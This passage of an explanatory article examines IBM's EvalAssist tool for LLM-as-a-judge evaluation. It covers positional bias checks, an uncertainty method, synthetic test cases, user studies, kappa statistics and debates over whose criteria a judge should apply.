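The judges generally did better at pairwise comparison than at direct assessment, but pairwise comparison can require many comparisons. EvalAssist ranks outputs by win rate after comparing every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* outputs.

| Outputs | Direct assessments | Pairwise comparisons | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
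| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 |

The participant who imagined five models with 20 configurations each would have 100 headlines per article, which makes 4,950 pairs to compare. If the tool checks the order of the options, both methods take twice as many runs, but 200 direct assessments are still far fewer than 9,900 comparisons. Each comparison also needs several prompts. Comparing every pair is therefore reasonable for a handful of models, but not for 100 configurations.

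A win rate is also relative, so one summary of an article can come first even if all five contain errors. Direct assessment is the better choice for our engineer, who needs to know whether each summary is faithful. Pairwise comparison makes more sense for finding the most readable summary, since readability is hard to define but fairly easy to compare. *EvalAssist insights on task specific evaluations and AI assisted judgement strategy preferences* reports an experiment on such choices with 15 practitioners.

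### Swapping the order

Judges can have a positional bias, a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. To detect this, EvalAssist runs each evaluation twice, changing the order the second time. If the judge picks summary A when A comes first but summary B when B comes first, EvalAssist displays a red warning. In direct assessment, the tool shuffles the answer options instead.

Users have to decide what to do with a flagged result. Pan and colleagues suggest treating it as a tie, which is sensible for a ranking. For a faithfulness check, it would be safer to have a person read the summary.

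Passing the test is only weak evidence that a verdict is right. A judge that chose at random would still prefer the same summary both times in about half of all cases. A criterion with five options has 120 possible orders, and two runs cover only two of them. A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a judge voted 32 times on each pair of responses, and on average 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness matched its majority choice. The paper warns that this consistency does not show that the judge reflects human preferences. (In that study the judge did agree with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but the researchers needed human judgements to find that out.)

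### Estimating a judge's uncertainty

A more demanding test is to give the judge an argument for each possible answer and see whether its verdict changes. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wagner, Desmond and seven colleagues, including Ashktorab, developed a method that does this.

For a criterion with *n* options, the judge first writes *n* assessments, each of which argues that a different option is correct. The method then puts each assessment back into the original task and records the probability of every option. Call the probability of option *i* after the argument for option *j* *p<sub>ij</sub>*. The average for option *i* is

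*u<sub>i</sub>* = (*p*<sub>*i*1</sub> + *p*<sub>*i*2</sub> + … + *p<sub>in</sub>*) / *n*.

A verdict counts as low uncertainty if exactly one option has an average at or above a chosen threshold and the judge originally picked that option. Every other verdict counts as high uncertainty. For the summary with the wrong day, the probabilities might look like this:

| Option | After an argument for "Yes" | After an argument for "No" | Average |
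|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| No | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.7, "No" is a low-uncertainty verdict, because even an argument for "Yes" barely changed the judge's answer. If the judge had agreed with whichever argument it was given, both averages would have been near 0.5 and the verdict would have counted as high uncertainty. The procedure takes *n* + *n*² calls to the model, which is 6 for two options and 30 for five.

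Wagner and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, counting a verdict as accurate if it matched a human rater's choice. These are the results for the largest of the Llama models they used, Llama-3-70B:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all verdicts | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| Reliance Study | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Feedback Collection | 40% | 100% | 37% |
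| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| FeedbackQA | 69% | 71% | 67% |

The method looks useful on the first two datasets, where a person could find a large share of the mistakes by concentrating on the high-uncertainty verdicts. The 100% figure is less impressive because fewer than 10% of the verdicts on that dataset were low uncertainty. On news summaries, the method made almost no difference for this model.

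Wagner and colleagues also say that low-uncertainty verdicts matched or exceeded the agreement between human raters on the two datasets where they could measure it, but their figures for summaries do not support this. Human raters agreed 60% of the time, and only the smallest model's low-uncertainty verdicts did better, at 75%. Fewer than 5% of that model's verdicts on summaries counted as low uncertainty. The researchers chose the best threshold for each dataset and model and do not describe testing it on separate data, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

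The method is "black-box" in that it does not require access to the model's internal workings. But it does require token probabilities, so it would not work with a service that returns only text.

### Generating test cases

Desmond and colleagues found that users tended to fit their criteria too closely to a few examples, so a criterion that worked on three summaries might fail on a fourth. In 2025 the team added a generator that writes more examples. For *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five practitioners, who were wary of synthetic data. One called it a "copy of a copy", in which each step could add bias. Several doubted that a language model could write ambiguous cases.

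The user chooses a task type, a domain such as healthcare or customer support, and a persona such as an angry customer or a medical researcher. The user also sets the length (one or two sentences for short, up to nine for long) and how many examples should match each answer option. Borderline cases count as an extra option.

The generator works in up to three steps. If the user wants borderline cases, a language model first writes a hidden description of what would fall between the criterion's options. For a toxicity criterion, it described sarcasm and ambiguous humour without direct insults. The model then writes any background the task needs, such as a customer's question about updating billing details. Finally, it writes a response for each intended verdict. All the responses in one run answer the same question, so the user can compare them easily.

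The intended verdict is not always a reliable label. In the worked example from Santillán Cooper and colleagues, the prompt asks for a toxic reply to the billing question, but the model's reply is polite and says only that the system can be "a little finicky". The example is meant to show a borderline case, so the printed prompt may be a mistake, but the reply would be mild even for a borderline case. Users need to read each example and decide the verdict themselves.

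*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how a borderline case can help refine a definition. Jane, an engineer, defines biased text as "considering only one perspective". The generator produces a text that attacks a government policy but briefly mentions another view. Jane considers the text biased, but the judge does not label it biased because it contains more than one perspective. So she redefines biased text as text that favours one side. This is a good use of the generator, although a model that works from the user's own options may be less likely to expose a problem that those options leave out.

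Users can also highlight part of an example and have a model rephrase, lengthen, shorten or replace it. For example, replacing "tech jobs" with "social work" in a sentence about women tests whether the judge's verdict depends on the occupation. Participants in the fairness study made similar swaps by hand.

EvalAssist lets users choose different models for generating and judging, so they can avoid having a model assess its own writing. The generator sometimes fails outright. When Santillán Cooper and colleagues requested ten borderline cases from each of six models, Mixtral Large failed four times and GPT-4o twice because of formatting errors, while three models had no failures. Running the request again often fixes the problem. Do and colleagues tested the generator with 24 practitioners, most of whom preferred it to finding or writing examples by hand.

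Other researchers have built related tools. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes one that tests judges on generated cases and lets people accept, edit or reject each case and its label.

### Release and use

IBM released EvalAssist in stages. The evaluation code was already public in Unitxt, IBM's open-source evaluation library, when Ashktorab and colleagues presented the tool at a workshop in April 2025. Geyer announced the open-source release of the web application on 16 June 2025. Version 1.0.0 followed on 28 October and version 1.0.5 on 28 November, according to *recent updates for evalassist* (2025), a release log from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The software is free and runs on a user's own computer, but according to IBM's *EvalAssist* page, the ready-made judges require an API key, a code that gives access to a model provider's service.

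Both 2025 papers on EvalAssist report more than 700 users inside IBM, but neither reports how many used it regularly or made decisions with it. Do and colleagues recruited their 24 practitioners through a large technology company's internal messaging platform, and 19 of them were unfamiliar with EvalAssist before the study.

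## Does human refinement make a language model judge more trustworthy?

EvalAssist lets people revise a criterion until the judge's results match their own judgments. Whether they should then trust the judge depends on how it handles outputs they have not checked. The tool's developers have published two relevant user studies, but only the second tested the finished criteria on separate examples.

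### Fifteen practitioners, six tasks each

At UIST 2025, a conference on user interfaces, Ashktorab and colleagues presented an experiment with 15 IBM employees who had experience of evaluating models. Participants wrote criteria for three things: whether a human resources chatbot's answers were faithful to a company document, whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive, and which summaries of a news article were good. Everyone did each task twice, once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison. They could run the judge as often as they liked, and they stopped when they were satisfied with the criterion. After each task they answered survey questions on a five-point scale. (*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, a 2024 preprint, is an earlier version of the same study, so it adds no separate evidence.)

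| Outcome | Direct assessment against pairwise comparison | Differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run | More with direct assessment (p = 0.003) | None reported |
| Agreement with the judge | No significant difference reported | Marginal (p = 0.08) |
| Trust in the judge | Not significant | Not significant |
| Helpfulness of the bias warning | Not significant | Not significant |
| Helpfulness of explanations | Higher with direct assessment (p = 0.014) | Not significant |
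| Mental workload | Not significant (p = 0.10) | Higher for summaries than for chatbot answers (p = 0.001) |

According to the paper's conclusion, people and judges agreed more under direct assessment, but the results do not support this. With 15 people, the study could also have missed real differences in agreement or trust.

Participants ran 131 evaluations over 90 tasks. The reported difference between the two methods was 0.72 evaluations per task, which implies an average of about 1.8 for direct assessment and 1.1 for pairwise comparison. People who compared pairs usually ran the judge once and stopped, so the experiment provides little evidence about refining pairwise criteria. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people ran more evaluations with direct assessment because they felt more engaged and in control. The direct assessment criteria may also have needed more revision.

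The result for explanations may come from the screen layout. In pairwise comparison, users had to click on a result and read a separate explanation for every pair, and some never noticed the explanations. The result (p = 0.014) would also not be significant after a simple correction for testing six outcomes.

The judge showed positional bias in 35% of the evaluations. Participants found the warning more helpful when it appeared than when it did not, and one said it prompted them to simplify and rephrase the criteria. Seven people preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four wanted both or said it depended on the task, which is too even a split to recommend one method for everyone.

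### Why a person and a judge come to agree

Ideally, agreement rises because the criterion has improved. In direct assessment, 37% of the changes made a definition more specific. For example, one participant's criterion said that an inclusive email should mention different cultures and holidays, and they added that it should use words such as "festive" that belong to no single culture.

But agreement can also rise because people change their answers to match the judge's. Some participants changed their expected results partway through, often after an explanation convinced them. One said the judge applied their own faithfulness criterion more accurately than they did and had revealed gaps in their quick assessment. This participant may well have been correcting a mistake, since people do make mistakes when they read quickly, but could also have been relying too much on the judge. The experiment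 cannot distinguish between the two because it had no independent set of right answers.

A third possibility is that the criterion fits only the examples on the screen, a problem the test-case generator was later meant to reduce. Ashktorab and colleagues saw this repeatedly. One criterion asked whether the summary described Vivien Leigh's dress, including its price and date, which can't be applied to an article about an election. Participants also switched judge models, which made up 18% of the changes in direct assessment. Trying several judges is sensible, but choosing the one that agrees with the participant on four summaries carries the same risk.

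People's standards can also change for good reasons. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible tests for each one, either as code or as prompts for a judge. The user gives outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen picks the tests that best match those grades. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria, and some changed earlier grades.

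Criteria drift makes it hard to say which human grades a judge should match. If someone marks a summary as good on Monday and as bad on Tuesday, the change may reflect a better understanding of the task or the influence of an explanation the judge produced in between. Researchers could test this by having people regrade some outputs without seeing the judge's results.

### What a percentage of agreement leaves out

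Suppose a person and a judge each answer "yes" for 70 of 100 outputs, and they agree on 80:

| | Judge says "yes" | Judge says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Person says "yes" | 60 | 10 |
| Person says "no" | 10 | 20 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two people who answered at random, each saying "yes" 70% of the time, would agree on 58% of the outputs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

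*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Here it comes to (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The difference between agreement and kappa matters most when failures are rare. In a validation test for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether each of 105 responses contained a faithful description. It said that all of them did, and missed the three that the researchers had judged unfaithful. Agreement was 97%, but kappa works out at zero. Three failures are too few to measure how well a judge detects them, so more are needed. The researchers did gather a separate set of challenging cases.

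Both IBM user studies measured raw agreement. EvalGen is more informative here because it separately reports how many of the bad outputs the tests catch and how many of the good ones they wrongly fail.

### Refining criteria on synthetic cases

A larger and more varied set of test cases should make it harder to fit a criterion to a few examples. Do and colleagues tested EvalAssist's generator of synthetic cases with 24 practitioners from seven countries. Each person wrote two criteria, one for bias in sentences from news articles and one for politeness in requests, and used the generator for only one of them. Without it, they could write their own cases or take them from ten real examples, and 13 people used the examples.

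Twenty of the 24 participants (83%) preferred the generator, two preferred working by hand, and two had no preference. Those who liked the generator mentioned its speed and the variety of cases. Participants used about nine cases with it and five without, in roughly the same time and with no significant difference in workload. They were about equally satisfied with their final criteria either way.

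The generator may also have discouraged some narrow criteria. Six people copied an example into the criterion or tied it to a particular subject when working by hand, and one did so when using the generator. One person working by hand wrote a rule about whether the text was a single sentence, which has little to do with bias.

Before the session, participants had rated 20 separate examples for each task. Do and colleagues later ran the finished criteria on these, which is the most useful test in either study:

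| | With the generator | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the participant's own test cases | 85% | 89% |
| Agreement on the separate examples | 57% | 59% |

Neither difference between the two methods was significant. The paper calls synthetic cases as effective as hand-made ones, and the averages are close, but 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference either way.

The drop from the first row to the second is much larger. A judge that picked options at random would match about half of the bias ratings and a third of the politeness ratings, so 57% is better than guessing but not good enough to apply to thousands of outputs unchecked. Agreement may have dropped because participants fitted their criteria to their own cases, because the separate examples were harder, or because participants had changed their standards since rating them. Do and colleagues did not run the participants'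 first drafts on the same examples, so we don't know whether refinement raised agreement, lowered it or left it unchanged.

The preference for the generator also calls for caution, because EvalAssist's developers ran both studies, each with participants from a single company, who may have been reluctant to criticise a colleague's tool. Do and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the criteria may also have been high because people tend to value things they have made themselves. These problems affect the ratings more than the agreement figures, which come from logged results. The low figures on the separate examples are if anything more credible because the tool's developers published them.

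### Circular tests

Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five practitioners, who worried that a model would in effect be testing itself (circularity) and that bias would build up from one "copy" to the next (compounded bias). Suppose a model treats only crude insults as toxic. It writes crude insults when asked for toxic replies and labels them correctly when asked to judge them. The user sees perfect agreement and never learns that the model misses veiled insults.

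EvalAssist uses separate models for generating and judging, varies personas, includes borderline cases, and has the user give a verdict on each case. These precautions are reasonable, but two models can share a blind spot, and a user can't label a case that is never generated. Santillán Cooper and colleagues also promise in their abstract to use grounding in retrieved documents, which could bring in more realistic material, but they don't explain in the paper how this works.

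In the study with 24 practitioners, Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and judged the cases, so it did not test separate models. Agreement was no higher on synthetic cases than on hand-made ones, so there is no sign that using the same model for both tasks inflated it, but the experiment was not designed to detect this. Do and colleagues also found that the generator sometimes produced repetitive text when asked for several cases with the same settings, and that its text lacked the slang and grammatical errors of real writing. It would therefore be wise to include real examples in the final check, even if synthetic ones are more convenient for drafting.

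### Would a better judge solve the problem?

The judge models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The 15 practitioners in the experiment could choose from Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, which was trained specifically for evaluation. Some of the disagreement may have come from the judge's failure to apply a good criterion. One participant complained that the judge was opinionated and didn't enforce the criteria they had written.

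Independent research suggests that the choice of judge makes a large difference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B. That model came fifth on MT-Bench, which records which chatbot answers people prefer, with a kappa of 0.465. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it came 20th with 0.283, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. A team that chose Llama for its results on preferences would have had a poor judge of correctness. (The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several other models, which might do better with it on.)

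Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute this to chance agreement, but part of the gap arises because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called ties. They also found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated a test, yet favoured one position, choosing it about 69% of the time. Rerunning a judge is therefore no substitute for swapping the order of the answers, which EvalAssist does.

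Newer judges can come close to human reliability on some tasks. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research integrity norms, three people labelled 1,000 responses, and the kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.857 and 0.868 against their consensus. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports similar figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.815 to 0.877. Ten medical studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had a median of 0.78.

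The IBM results, then, do not show that language model judges are generally unreliable. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.66, but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. A good average can hide weak agreement on one criterion, so a team using several criteria needs to check each of them.

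The test in *SciIntBench* also differs from the IBM studies in that its judge had a stable standard to match. Its three annotators applied the same written rules and mostly agreed. A practitioner using EvalAssist is often working alone and still deciding what the standard should be. A stronger model should apply a clear criterion more accurately, but the practitioner would still have to choose the criterion.

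### Whose criteria?

People's criteria for the party invitation varied widely. Some of the 15 practitioners thought an inclusive email should mention Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa, Diwali and other holidays, while others thought it should mention no particular culture. One required the gift exchange to stay within a $40 budget. The same email could pass or fail depending on which person the judge agreed with, even if that agreement were perfect. Ashktorab and colleagues therefore recommend that everyone with a stake in the result, including end users, help decide what words like "inclusive" mean before anyone relies on a judge.

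Tools can help people write criteria, but people still have to make that decision. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) describes MetricMate, a 2025 tool that helps users define criteria to suit their task and expectations. Ashktorab co-authored a 2025 case study on evaluating agile "epics", which are descriptions of large pieces of software work. Developers rely on an epic to know what to build, so a criterion that satisfies its author may not satisfy them.

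Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, make a broader argument against a single standard. Alignment here means getting a model to behave according to chosen values. They object that the main AI companies align their models with generic ideals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, as if one set of values suited every situation. They propose specifying three things instead:

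- **Competence** is what the model needs, which may be knowledge, skills or behaviours such as politeness.
- **Transience** is how far a requirement depends on its context. A rule against stealing applies generally (they call this "semantic"), whereas a company's rule that a manager must approve air tickets in advance is "episodic".
- **Audience** is whom the model serves, from one person to a small group, a community or everyone.

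Under this scheme, the criterion for the party email concerns a behaviour, applies to one occasion and serves a company's staff. That is a more useful starting point than asking whether the email is harmless. The paper's example is a hypothetical mental health counselling system, which might emphasise individual therapy in the United States and family and community in China. But a standard fitted to a national culture can still be too general for the people in it. The Chinese version might make its output accessible to relatives, though some Chinese clients would surely want to keep their counselling private.

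Varshney and colleagues suggest narrowing the scope until few conflicts of values remain, which they hope will avoid many disputes, but they do not explain how to choose the right scope. Whoever sets the scope can also exclude the people who disagree. Peter and Devlin argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current methods already impose a narrow group's preferences on a wide range of users and concentrate control in powerful institutions. A company that writes its own criteria may be closer to its users than an AI developer, but it can do the same on a smaller scale. Narrowing the scope would not have settled the argument about the party email either, because the practitioners who disagreed worked for the same company and were looking at the same email.
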